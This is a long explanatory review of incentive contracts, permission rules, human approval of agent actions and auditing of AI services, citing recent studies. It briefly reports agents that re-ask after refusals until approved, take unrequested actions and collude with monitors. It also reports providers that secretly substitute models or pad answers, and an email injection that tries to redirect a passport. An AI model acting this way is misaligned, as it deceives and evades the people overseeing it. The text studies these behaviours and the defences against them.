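*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula for how much of a user's intent is lost along a chain of agents. If each agent loses a fraction ε of what the user wanted, the total loss after *k* agents is 1 − (1 − ε)^*k*. At 3% per agent, an illustrative figure, this is about 14% after five agents and 26% after ten. The formula assumes that nobody corrects earlier mistakes, but one good test near the end of the chain could catch many of them.

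An intermediary's profit margin can leave the principal with less. *Contracting with a Mechanism Designer* (Bai, Feng and colleagues, 2025) studies a principal that can reach workers only through an intermediary, such as a crowdsourcing platform. In one example, an attempt at a task is worth 2 on average, and either of two workers could make it. Each worker's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and only that worker knows it. If the principal could deal with the workers directly, it could always get the task attempted and keep 1.33 on average. The best contract with the intermediary pays it 42% of the result and leaves the principal 0.77 on average. The intermediary won't pay a worker more than 0.42, because it wants to protect its margin, so nobody attempts the task a third of the time.

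Bai and colleagues prove that no other contract with the intermediary would do better here than the linear one, so the linear contract doesn't cause the loss. Under a standard condition on the distribution of costs, the ratio between dealing directly and using an intermediary is at most about 3, and competition brings it closer to 1 as the number of workers grows.

More intermediaries can make the loss larger. In the earlier model of a provider that secretly chooses how many tokens to spend, the best share was 20% when the first token cost 4% of what it added. Now suppose intermediaries stand between the principal and that provider. They know its costs and add nothing of their own, and each passes on the share that maximises its own profit. As before, *M* is the highest accuracy the model can reach.

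| Intermediaries | Share the principal pays | Share that reaches the provider | Accuracy achieved | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 0.80*M* | 0.64*M* |
| One | 25% | 10% | 0.60*M* | 0.45*M* |
| Two | 29% | 7% | 0.42*M* | 0.30*M* |

Each intermediary reduces the principal's payoff by about a third. An intermediary might be worth that much if it divides up the job well or finds a better model, but not if it merely resells access.

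The principal could recover most of the loss by controlling what the intermediary offers. *Delegated Contracting* (2025) analyses a principal that can't talk to the final agent but can restrict the terms its intermediary may propose. In the example with one intermediary, the principal could pay 21% and require the intermediary to pass on 20%. It would then keep 0.63*M*, but would need a way to check what the provider received.

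Margins add up only when the layers are separate businesses. If a provider's main model calls ten of its own smaller models, the provider bears all the costs and receives all the pay, so the chain contains only one agent in the economist's sense. The chain may still lose information.

### What agents could gain by colluding

Collusion usually harms a principal, but it can help when agents share in a joint success. Suppose the two agents in the bug-fixing example make a binding agreement to pool their pay and costs. They then behave like a single provider, so the principal can get both to work by paying them 16% in total instead of 32%.

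Malenfant's game has the same feature. Each agent receives 0.65 − *k* if both make the effort and 0.35 if neither does. A pair bound by an agreement would therefore keep working until the cost *k* reached 0.30, rather than stopping at 0.15. GPT-5.6 Sol mostly kept working up to 0.30, so it acted more like the bound pair, although it had no agreement to enforce.

Agents can also coordinate without side payments, by acting on a signal they all see. *Multi-Agent Contracts* cites later work showing that even the best such coordination improves the principal's payoff by at most a constant factor.

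Collusion does more harm when pay depends on how agents compare with each other. Rauba and colleagues suggest that designers of multi-agent systems could use tournaments, an idea from economics in which the best performer wins a prize. Suppose two providers compete for $10 and good work costs each of them $2. If both do good work, each wins half the time and earns $3 on average. If they agree to skip the effort, each still wins half the time but earns $5 on average, and the principal pays the same $10 for worse work.

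Pay based on one agent's report about another has a similar weakness, because the two agents can collude. *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (2026) analyses contracts in which agents higher up a hierarchy assess those below them, and the principal uses its own information to maintain the incentives of those at the top. Suppose that a provider can save $4 by running a cheaper model, and that it gets paid if a monitor approves its work. If the monitor loses nothing by approving bad work, the two can split the $4. If the principal rechecks one report in ten, deterring them requires a combined loss of at least $40 each time it finds a false report. A company that runs both the provider and the monitor can collude without a side payment.

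*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) proposes limiting what a colluding group may do by giving any chain of agents only the permissions of its least trusted member. That could keep the group away from dangerous tasks, but it wouldn't stop the worker and the monitor from sharing the $4 on a task they are allowed to do.

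## Can simple permission rules do the work of pay?

Developers and users mostly control AI agents by limiting what they may do, not by paying for results. They can keep an agent out of certain files, cap its spending or require a person's approval for some actions. Economists have studied a formal version of this problem, called delegation, since the 1970s. In it, the principal can't pay the agent and can only accept or reject what it proposes. Regulators are often in this position. For example, an agency can block a merger, but it can't pay the companies to propose a better one.

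### Accepting or rejecting a proposal

In the main model of *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (Kleinberg and Kleinberg, 2018), the agent examines *n* candidate solutions, each drawn independently at random. Each candidate has one value to the principal and another to the agent, and the two may conflict. The agent proposes one candidate, and the principal, who never sees the others, accepts it if it meets a rule announced in advance. Otherwise both get nothing. The benchmark is the value the principal would expect from examining the same *n* candidates itself and taking the best.

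More elaborate procedures, such as menus or several rounds of messages, don't improve on this. The principal can instead announce every candidate the procedure could select as its list of acceptable proposals, and the agent will propose the one it would have steered the procedure towards.

Suppose a coding agent writes ten patches whose values to the principal are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the principal searched the patches itself and picked the best, it would expect a value of 0.91. If it delegates and accepts only patches worth at least 0.8, at least one of the ten qualifies 89% of the time. The principal then expects at least 0.89 × 0.8 = 0.71, even if the agent always proposes the worst patch that qualifies. With such an agent, the exact expected value is 0.78, because even the worst qualifying patch is usually worth a little more than 0.8.

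| Threshold | Chance that no patch qualifies | Payoff if the agent proposes the worst qualifying patch | Payoff if its preferences are unrelated to the principal's | Payoff if it proposes the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 0.93 | 50% | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The agent's preferences matter enormously without a threshold, but hardly at all with a threshold of 0.8. Against the most hostile agent, the best threshold is about 0.77. The principal loses 0.04 by setting it 0.1 too low and 0.09 by setting it 0.1 too high. A principal who is unsure should therefore err in the agent's favour, as with the share in a linear contract.

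### The gambler and the prophet

Kleinberg and Kleinberg prove that some threshold always secures at least half of the benchmark, whatever the agent wants and however the values are distributed. Their proof uses a "prophet inequality", a guarantee that a gambler can expect at least some fraction of what a prophet gets. The gambler sees random prizes one at a time and must either take the current one and stop or lose it for good. The prophet knows all the prizes in advance and takes the largest.

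The agent proposes its favourite among the candidates that meet the threshold. A gambler using the same threshold would take the same candidate if the prizes arrived in the agent's order of preference, favourite first. The principal corresponds to the gambler, and a principal searching alone corresponds to the prophet. The agent controls the order, but the prophet inequality holds for any order.

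The threshold θ that secures half is the median of the best candidate's value, so that at least one candidate exceeds θ exactly half the time. (If values come in lumps, the principal may also need to choose between "above θ" and "at least θ".) Let *eᵢ* be the expected excess of candidate *i* over θ, counting zero when it falls short. The best candidate can't be worth more than θ plus all the excesses added together, so the prophet expects at most

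θ + *e*₁ + … + *eₙ*.

The principal accepts something half the time, which is worth at least θ/2. It also collects candidate *i*'s excess whenever *i* is the only one that qualifies. No other candidate qualifies at least half the time, so this adds at least *eᵢ*/2 for each candidate. The principal therefore expects at least

½(θ + *e*₁ + … + *eₙ*),

which is half of the prophet's upper limit.

For the ten patches, this threshold is 0.93 (the bottom row of the table), which leaves the principal 0.48. A threshold of 0.8 does much better here, so the theorem's threshold, though safe for any distribution, is often a poor choice when the principal knows the distribution.

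If the agent's values are unrelated to the principal's and both vary continuously, the guaranteed fraction rises to 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%. If the principal can also see how much the agent gains from a proposal, it can set a higher bar for proposals that benefit the agent more, such as a patch that builds in the provider's own paid service. The guarantee then approaches 74.5% as the number of candidates, *n*, grows. But the formula includes a factor of 1 − 6/*n*, so the guarantee exceeds 63% only when the agent examines at least 40 candidates.

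In general, no rule can guarantee the principal more than half of what it would get by searching alone. Suppose ordinary patches are worth 1, one in a thousand is worth 100, and the agent always prefers the ordinary ones. With ten patches, a principal searching alone would get 1.99 on average. If it accepts ordinary patches, the agent proposes one almost every time and the principal gets about 1. If it accepts only the rare ones, it gets 100 about 1% of the time, which also averages about 1. Accepting only some of the ordinary patches barely helps.

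### Permission doesn't buy effort

The theorem takes the number of candidates, *n*, as given. Kleinberg and Kleinberg describe *n* as the effort the agent commits to, and conclude that the principal needs to know *n* more than the agent's preferences. If a provider secretly examines three patches instead of ten, a principal with a threshold of 0.8 may expect a value of only 0.44 instead of 0.78. Payment is meant to solve this moral hazard, which the main model leaves out.

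A threshold can motivate some search if the agent gains from acceptance. Each patch has a one-in-five chance of reaching 0.8, so the agent keeps looking only if acceptance is worth at least five times the cost of writing a patch. At a threshold of 0.93, acceptance must be worth about fifteen times that cost. A provider usually gains from acceptance through a fee, and a fixed fee for each accepted patch is a threshold contract. So a permission rule can replace pay in steering which solution the agent chooses from those it finds, but the agent needs another reason to search.

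Kleinberg and Kleinberg include search costs in a second model. Both sides know the options and each one's value, chance of working and cost to investigate. The principal scores each option by dividing its investigation cost by its chance of working, then subtracting the result from its value. A $200 fix that costs $10 to investigate and works one time in four scores 200 − 10/0.25 = $160. Setting a threshold on this score again guarantees the principal at least half of what it could get alone, after costs. If the agent can investigate only a limited number of options, the guarantee is about 32%. The model assumes that the agent's own gain makes every option worth investigating, and that an option either works as expected or fails completely.

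Later work shows how much this last assumption matters. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), a survey of costly search, calls the principal's loss from delegating the "delegation gap". Bechtel, Dughmi and Patel (2022) extended the all-or-nothing case to choosing several compatible options. For more general values, they found that no constant fraction is possible, even if the agent doesn't bear the search costs. They recovered a constant fraction for some problems in two ways. One frees the agent from the search costs and also discounts those costs when judging the principal's result. The other lets the principal decide, before delegating, how the two will share the costs.

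The agent must also be able to keep every candidate until it has finished searching. Suppose the first patch is worth 1 to both the principal and the agent. One time in ten, the agent can find a second patch that is also worth 1 to the principal but 20 to the agent. If the agent has to submit or discard the first patch before looking for the second, it will discard the first. The principal then gets 0.1 on average instead of 1, and no threshold on the patch's value to the principal can prevent this.

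For AI agents, the most doubtful assumption is that the principal can measure a proposal's value. Suppose one patch in twenty is worthless but passes the principal's test, and the agent prefers such patches because they are easier to write. The agent finds at least one among ten candidates 40% of the time, and among a hundred more than 99% of the time, so a more diligent search leaves the principal worse off.

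Finally, in the model, the search itself is harmless. But a coding agent runs commands and opens files while it looks for a solution, and a rule about the final proposal can't prevent damage done during that search. Most practical schemes therefore limit the agent's actions as well as, or instead of, its proposals.

### Limits on resources

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) uses "contract" to mean a specification that involves no payment. It lists the agent's inputs, required output, permitted tools, budgets, deadline, success criteria and reasons for stopping. As motivation, Ye and Tan cite a system in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill.

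The main experiment used 70 programming problems. One agent wrote code, and another tested it and could ask for changes. The limited version had a budget of 50,000 tokens and three rounds, and its prompts showed how much of the budget remained. The other version had six rounds and no token limit.

| | Six rounds, no token limit | Three rounds, 50,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average tokens per problem | 34,606 | 3,461 |
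| Standard deviation | about 72,700 | about 3,200 |
| Problems solved | 42 | 37 |

Token use fell by 90% and its variance by a factor of 525. The token budget probably contributed little to the average reduction, because average use was far below 50,000. The smaller number of rounds and the reminders in the prompts may explain more of it, but the experiment didn't test them separately.

The difference in problems solved could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.13), but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss. A real loss would outweigh the saving. At $10 per million tokens, the limits saved about $22 in total, while five lost solutions would cost $1,000 if each were worth $200, like the bug fix in earlier examples. Tight limits therefore look unattractive for routine savings. A much looser limit would still have prevented the $47,000 bill while interrupting far fewer useful runs.

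The other three experiments show a similar trade-off:

- On 50 logic puzzles, success rose from 70% to 86% when the model could reason at medium effort for up to 90 seconds, instead of answering within 30 seconds without extended reasoning.
- On 24 crisis-communication tasks, limits and an explicit quality target cut tokens by 23% with no detectable loss of quality. One agent without limits got stuck evaluating its work and never submitted anything.
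- On 50 research topics, the budgets given to three cooperating agents never added up to more than the total. The software enforces this when it assigns the budgets, so the result shows only that the software works. One agent still used 56,000 tokens against a budget of 40,000.

That overrun occurs because a provider reports total token use only after a call to the model has finished, so the system can block the next call but can't stop an expensive one halfway. The system also can't tell whether an agent finished quickly or gave up. A cap limits overspending, but a provider on a flat fee is tempted to spend too little.

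### A proof before every action

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a much finer-grained kind of permission rule. The parties write down conditions that must hold throughout the task. Before each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action can't break them. A program called the Airlock, which controls the agent's only access to its tools, checks the proof and runs the action only if the proof is correct.

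Their example is a travel agency's agent arranging a three-night family trip. It may commit at most €2,000, book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and send the passport only to the consulate. The hotel ratings come from a model and prompt that both sides fixed at the start. When the agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, the booking fails because the agent can't prove that the rating is high enough. When a malicious email tells it to send the passport elsewhere, that fails too. The Airlock doesn't need to detect the commission or recognise the email as an attack.

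The proof must cover every result that the tool's description allows and every possibility consistent with what the agent can see. If a payment might incur a fee, the agent must show that the total stays within €2,000 even with the highest possible fee. The agent can still divide the budget between the hotels as it likes. A conventional rule might need a limit for each booking, which would either block some harmless choices or let the total exceed the budget.

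Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the conditions hold throughout execution, even if the agent is malicious, and they have formalised the argument in the proof assistant Lean. The guarantee depends on things outside the agent, including accurate descriptions of the tools and an Airlock that the agent can't bypass. They don't measure how much work agents complete under the scheme. It can block a safe action if the agent can't find a proof in time, or if an overly cautious description of a tool makes the action impossible to prove safe. They sensibly recommend that future tests count completed tasks as well as violations, because a system that rejects every action would have no violations but complete no tasks.

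For simple conditions such as a budget, writing the contract will probably be harder than finding the proofs. A contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates to match allows a useless trip. A hotel can also write its description to get a good rating from the model. If the agent sends what it sees to an outside company's model, that company receives the information even though every action has a valid proof.

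The scheme also relies on pay. The family deposits €300 at the start, and the Airlock releases it to the agency when the agent proves that the bookings are confirmed and the consulate has granted the visa. If the consulate refuses the visa or a deadline is missed, the family gets its money back and the agency bears the loss. The permission rules prevent harm along the way, but the agency's incentive to finish comes from this payment, which is a threshold contract.

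### Certifying the agent

A scheme can check an agent once and then give it access, instead of checking each action. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, apply this idea to a dispute between users and online platforms over whether a user who may buy something through their own account may have an AI agent do it for them. Developers have less reason to invest in good agents if the platform can refuse any agent it likes, but the platform and its other users bear some of the risk if it has to admit them all. Zhang and Xu propose that a platform must admit any agent that meets a published standard and has the user's authorisation, and may refuse any other. The standard would include requirements for security, activity logs, limits on data collection and the user's ability to withdraw access.

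In the model, an agent's risk is ρ₀/(1 + ρ₁*i*), where *i* is the developer's investment and ρ₀ is the risk without any investment. With illustrative values of 0.15 for ρ₀ and 2 for ρ₁, lowering the permitted risk from 0.10 to 0.05 raises the required investment from 0.25 to 1. The cost rises with the square of the investment, so it becomes sixteen times as high. If the standard is too strict, developers don't seek certification and the platform can refuse them all. If it is moderately strict, they invest just enough to pass, as a provider would under a threshold contract.

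The model uses one number for the developer's investment in both usefulness and safety, so it can't represent an agent that is highly capable but unsafe, the kind a certifier should worry about most. Zhang and Xu acknowledge that the model can't separate the investment's effects on usefulness and safety, and that their simulations only illustrate how the model works. They don't estimate how many real tasks certification would prevent or delay.

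A certificate is also weak evidence about any particular action. A certified shopping agent can still buy the wrong thing, and an update can change its behaviour after the test. Certifiers will make mistakes, so Zhang and Xu recommend monitoring and suspension for unsafe agents that pass, and appeals for good agents that fail.

### How people answer approval requests

Many systems leave the difficult cases to a person. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested how well this works by having 113 people who did not work in software each supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. The assigned tasks required 11 of the actions, and the other 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

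One group approved or denied every action. In the second group, a language model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group set four rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Person decides every action | Model refers some actions | Four rules set in advance |
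|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The agent completed nearly all of the required actions in every group. Participants with rules were the least protected from unrequested actions, mainly because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then usually said yes. They had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in their group. They approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that decided everything. Even so, all three groups reported a strong sense of control.

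The evidence for these differences has some limits. Yan added people to the group with rules after the initial random assignment, and the difference between that group and the group with the model was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The simulated day also took about eleven minutes, and participants did not risk their own money or messages.

The language model referred all seven unrequested actions and three of the 11 required actions to the participants. If the system had blocked everything the model referred, it would have stopped every unrequested action but completed only 73% of the required work. Asking the participants recovered most of the remaining work, but they also approved 46% of the unrequested actions.

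People who use agents every day may be even less attentive. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let actions through automatically, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request didn't explain what the action would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits any code in the script. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval requests in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line.

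A long record of approvals is weak evidence that a user trusts the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep working. A system that learned from those approvals to ask less often could treat inattention as standing permission. The study also notes that agents look for another route after a refusal. If a user has a 40% chance of approving each request for an unwanted action, regardless of earlier refusals, an agent that asks in up to three different ways gets approval 78% of the time.

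### Coarse, fine and adaptive rules

Yan's four categories were too coarse to separate good actions from bad ones, because none of the four rules could depend on whether an action was part of the task. A rule against spending would have blocked the lounge pass but also the airport ride the user had asked for, so "ask" was a reasonable choice. A $20 spending limit would have blocked the pass but allowed an unrequested $12 insurance policy.

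Finer categories require a way to sort actions into them. Yan compared several ways of labelling 120 software tools by what they can do. A scheme with three broad levels (read, write and administer) exactly matched human reviewers' labels for 17% of the tools, and a language model matched them for 73%. But when Yan simulated "never" rules using the model's labels, the rules missed 14% of the tools they should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. The labels also describe what a tool can do in general, not what it will do with a particular request.

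Even accurate rules for single actions can miss a harmful combination. An agent might be allowed to read customer records and to send email, but not to email those records to an outsider. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes showing reviewers how a request combines with earlier steps, instead of a chronological list of actions. A condition on the overall result, like the travel agent's total budget, addresses the same problem without relying on a reviewer's attention, but only if someone thought to write it.

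*Intelligent AI Delegation* argues against fixed rules altogether. It says oversight should change with the task and the circumstances, and an agent should sometimes question a request that its rules allow. A task whose result is easy to check, such as a mathematical proof, needs little trust in the agent. An irreversible action, such as making a financial trade or deleting a database, needs stricter control than drafting an email. The paper proposes a design framework and does not measure how much work such oversight would delay. An adaptive system must also judge the risk of each action correctly, and it can miss the same hidden effects that a fixed rule misses.

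Much of this advice doesn't require adaptive rules. A fixed rule can let an agent edit drafts freely, require approval before it sends them and forbid it to delete the only copy of a file. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, recommends three levels of this kind, along with checkpoints that let developers undo an agent's changes. In Yan's study, the agent asked to delete an old work timesheet permanently, and more than a third of the people who decided on every action approved the deletion. If the agent could only have moved files to a recycling bin, that mistake would have been easy to undo.

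## What does simplicity make easier to audit?

An auditor usually checks after the fact whether the parties applied a scheme as written and whether the evidence behind it is true, whereas a person who answers an approval request judges one action before it happens. For a payment scheme, the auditor checks whether both sides understand the terms, whether the firm measured the result correctly, whether the payment follows from the result, and whether the agent acted as it claimed.

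Suppose an auditor reviews a month of bug fixes from a provider that promised to run a large model. The firm values each fix at 1 to 5.2, as in the six-outcome example. The provider could be paid under a simple contract, which gives it 67% of the value, the share that made the agent work in that example, or under the optimal contract, which pays 3.93 for a fix worth 5 and nothing for one worth 5.2.

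| What the auditor checks | 67% share | Optimal contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides understand the terms | Explain one percentage | Explain three payments, and why the best result earns nothing |
| The firm measured the result correctly | Test the patch again | Test the patch again |
| The payment follows from the result | Multiply two numbers | Look up one number in a table |
| The provider ran the large model | Compare its answers with the large model's | Compare its answers with the large model's |

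The linear contract makes the terms much easier to check and the arithmetic a little easier. It doesn't help the auditor find a badly measured result or a substituted model, but it keeps small measurement errors cheap. If the firm's tests rate a fix worth 4.9 as worth 5, the firm overpays by 0.07 under the linear contract and by 3.78 under the optimal contract. Large errors are expensive under both contracts. A fix worth 1 that passes as worth 5 costs the firm an extra 2.68 under the linear contract and 3.93 under the optimal contract.

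### Understanding the terms

To measure how hard a contract's terms are to understand, it makes more sense to count the numbers needed to write them down than the distinct payments. In the example, the linear contract needs one number, the share, while the optimal contract needs three payments. Counting distinct payments would make the linear contract look harder to understand, because it pays six different amounts and the optimal contract pays only four.

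When the provider's costs are private, the optimal scheme may be a menu of payment schedules that the provider picks from. Alon and colleagues measure its complexity by the number of different schedules, which they call menu size. A linear contract has a menu size of 1. Optimal contracts have no upper limit on menu size, even if the number of outcomes is fixed. With *n* actions besides doing nothing, some problems need at least (*n* − 1)/2 schedules, so a provider with a thousand such actions might have to read 500 schedules. But menu size doesn't measure how hard each schedule is to follow, since the six-outcome example with the odd payments also has a menu size of 1.

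Common-sense checks can also mislead someone auditing an optimal contract. One such check is that a customer should do better when some providers become cheaper. This holds under a fixed share, because a provider with lower costs never chooses a less valuable action, but Alon and colleagues construct a case where it fails for the optimal contract. In their case, the customer does best by paying for an outcome that an ordinary provider reaches half the time. A provider with no costs can reach that outcome almost every time, through an action that would be prohibitively expensive for anyone else and adds almost no value. The customer therefore pays this provider about twice as much for nearly the same value. If a few such providers join the market, the customer's best possible payoff falls. An auditor who saw costs and payoffs fall together would wrongly suspect a mistake.

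There appears to be no direct test of whether people or language models find errors faster in simpler payment schemes. The closest evidence is about how well people understand such schemes. Abeler, Huffman and Raymond (2023), in *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision*, studied warehouse workers whose bonus depended on their speed compared with a target. The firm used their current speed to set later targets, so it paid to slow down a little. In an online experiment, only 19% of workers mentioned slowing down when they described the best strategy. The share was 44% in a simplified version that stated the financial consequence openly, made the calculation easier and removed random variation.

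Simplicity more than doubled the share who understood, yet most people still did not understand. Experience didn't help much, though some of these workers had spent up to ten months under such a scheme in the warehouse. In a separate field experiment with 1,294 new hires, the incentive to slow down reduced effort by a statistically insignificant 0.1%, while a model of fully rational workers predicted a reduction of at least 5.5%. The firm benefited from the confusion because people worked harder than the scheme gave them reason to. Whoever writes the terms may therefore have little interest in making them clear, so an auditor should ask the other party what it thinks it agreed to.

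### Recomputing the payment

A natural measure of how easy the computation is to audit is the number of inputs an outsider needs to repeat it. Under either contract, the outsider needs only the result and the terms, which are a share in the linear contract and a table in the optimal one. Confirming that those terms were the best available takes many more inputs. For the linear contract, the outsider needs the expected value and cost of each of the four actions, or eight numbers. For the optimal contract, the outsider needs 24 probabilities, four costs and six values, or 34 numbers.

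Economists have formalised this idea for systems that allocate places or goods. *A Theory of Auditability for Allocation Mechanisms* (Grigoryan and Möller, 2023) addresses the problem that participants don't see each other's reports, so they may not notice when an organiser departs from the promised rule. *Auditability in School Choice* (Grigoryan and Möller, 2024) applies the theory to school admissions. Under serial dictatorship, in which applicants choose in a fixed order, the private information of two applicants is enough to expose any departure. For example, one may hold a place that the other wanted and should have been offered first. Deferred acceptance, in which schools accept applicants provisionally and may later drop them for others, is at the other extreme, where exposing a departure can require information from many more applicants.

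Two providers whose contracts pay the same published share can compare their payments per dollar of result and see at once whether the customer has shortchanged one of them. In a team with separate shares, each agent's share depends on how much it adds to the work of the others, so no two members can do this check alone.

Published code weakens the case for simplicity here. The firm could publish the program that runs its optimal contract, and anyone with the inputs could rerun it and get 3.93. A computer can look up a payment in a table as easily as it can multiply. This argument seems right for the arithmetic of a single payment, provided that the inputs are public and the program gives the same answer each time.

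Neither condition always holds. The rule for school admissions is often public too, but applicants can't rerun it without everyone else's rankings. Repeatability is a problem when a language model grades the work. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, sent 100 questions to several online services and to their own copies of the same models, using the setting that always picks the most likely next token. The answers never matched exactly, probably because of differences in hardware and software. A firm can avoid this by running the grader itself under fixed conditions. TokenRhythm Technologies did so in *API-TAIL* (2026), a test for substituted models, by scoring one answer at a time with GPU routines that always give the same result.

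Even a perfect rerun shows only that the payment follows from the rule, not why the rule is right. The figure of 3.93 rests on estimates of what each action costs and how often it leads to each result. A slightly lower cost for action 4 would produce a completely different contract. If the firm had the cost wrong, rerunning its program would reproduce the same wrong payment. A linear share needs a justification too, but it rests on fewer estimates, so simplicity helps more with defending the terms than with checking the arithmetic.

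### Checking a token count

Payment per token is one of the simplest contracts, since the bill is a price multiplied by a count. But the provider reports the count and can profit by overstating it, so a customer who checks only the multiplication can still be overcharged.

*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* describes a test for a trusted auditor who can see the probabilities the model gives to each possible next token. The auditor sends a prompt, receives a text with a reported token count, and estimates how many tokens the model would use on average to write exactly that text. For an honest provider, the difference *E* between the reported and estimated counts averages zero. The auditor then bets against the provider, as in the earlier audit of announced quality, multiplying a score by 1 + λ*E* after each answer, where λ is the stake. A score above 20 counts as a breach, and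 an honest provider has at most a 5% chance of ever passing 20.

For a small Llama model, the stake was 0.07. If every answer had exactly one extra token and nothing else varied, the score would pass 20 after 45 answers, or after 16 with three extra tokens per answer. In simulations, the audit caught providers that split up to three tokens per answer within about 70 answers. It flagged no honest provider in 450 audits of up to 100 answers each. The test is sensitive, since one extra token in a 300-token answer adds only a third of a percent to the bill.

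The auditor can also use old bills that customers have saved, so a provider can't avoid detection by becoming honest when the audit begins. The main obstacle is access to the model. Anyone can access a model with published weights, but the provider or a regulator has to grant access to a closed one. The European Union's AI Act already lets authorities demand the source code of high-risk systems in some circumstances. The experiments used only simulated providers and small models.

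### Answers that are longer than they need to be

A provider can also report every token honestly but secretly make the model write more of them. The count is then correct, so the auditor has to find out how the provider produced the answer. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an audit that any customer can run without a trusted copy of the model or a record of the service's past answers.

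The customer sends each of 20 questions twice, in separate requests, once unchanged and once with an added request for a longer answer. The added request should make a normal service write much more, but a service that already stretches its answers has less room to do so. A question scores 2 if the answer doesn't grow and 1 if it grows by no more than 60%. The audit flags the service if the three highest scores add up to at least 3.

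On four open models, the audit raised an alarm 85% of the time, averaged over five ways of lengthening answers and every rate at which a provider might use them, from never to always. The false alarm rate was 0.02% when the service had no standing instructions. It averaged 1.8% when the service told the model to be a helpful assistant, but reached 7.3% for one model. With 50 questions instead of 20, the average detection rate rose to 94%.

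Chen and colleagues then tested 15 live services and flagged seven. They say this doesn't prove intent, because outsiders don't know how the services are set up. None of the four services selling GPT-4o-mini raised a signal, but four of the five selling GPT-5.4-mini did. Several resellers may be padding the same model, or the model itself may be less responsive to requests for longer answers. The audit can't distinguish these explanations because its thresholds came from other models. Running the audit on the official version of GPT-5.4-mini would be an easy way to find out.

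### Which model answered?

A useful measure of how easily an agent's conduct can be audited is the number of observations needed to detect a breach. In the earlier example, Opus had a pass rate of 61% and Sonnet had 50%. By a standard calculation, an auditor who sees only passes and failures needs about 125 tasks to tell them apart, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection. If the provider sends only one task in ten to Sonnet, the gap in pass rates shrinks to 1.1 points and the auditor needs about 12,000 tasks. The auditor needs the same number of tasks whether the customer pays a share, a fixed sum or a price per token.

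The text of the answers contains more evidence than the results do, but not always enough to identify the model that wrote them. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the answers of four models from those of compressed versions, which are cheaper to run. Accuracy stayed close to 50%, about the same as guessing. Similar classifiers had reached about 98% for unrelated models and about 80% for larger and smaller models in the same series. A test that compares two whole collections of answers could detect some compressed models, but not when only 20% of the answers came from the compressed model.

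Compression that is this hard to detect may also do little harm. The larger Llama 3 model's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 78.2% to 77.8% after compression, but the smaller model's score on a set of mathematics problems fell from 20% to 15%. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the promised model.

*API-TAIL* has since made partial substitution easier to detect. The auditor runs a copy of the promised model and calculates how surprising each answer would be coming from that model. Honest providers use different settings, which shift the scores of all their answers together, so the method first adjusts for a common shift. It then counts the answers that still look unusual and compares that count with the counts the promised model produces under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

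When a substitute produced 10% of the answers to 200 requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, with a median of 99%. Two older methods, adapted to the same conditions, detected none. On 26 honest services, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. An audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took a few minutes of computing.

When the substitute was the previous version of a Qwen model, served by the developer's own platform under ordinary user settings, the test never detected 10% substitution and detected 25% substitution only 7% of the time. When another company served the same old version, the test detected 10% substitution 69% of the time. The test also needs the promised model's weights, so it can't check whether a provider really ran Opus.

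Cai and colleagues see more promise in hardware. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a chip that can certify which program and model it ran. In their test with a small model, using one reduced the server's output by about 3% when it handled 64 requests at once, and by 15% for a single request. This approach would identify the model far more reliably than statistics can, but the provider has to install the hardware and the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

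### What an agent's records must contain

When an agent deletes files or sends messages, the auditor needs a record of those actions, because published code shows what the agent could do, not what it did. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calls an agent's run auditable if its record meets chosen minimum levels on five dimensions.

| Question for the auditor | Main measures |
|---|---|
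| What happened? | Share of relevant actions in the record, and share of the necessary details kept for each |
| In what context? | Share of phases recorded, including retries and approvals, and how much is missing |
| Did the agent follow the rules? | Share of rules for which the record can settle the matter |
| Who was responsible? | Share of actions traceable through the whole chain of delegation |
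| Is the evidence trustworthy? | Protection against tampering, from 0 (none) to 3 (digitally signed) |

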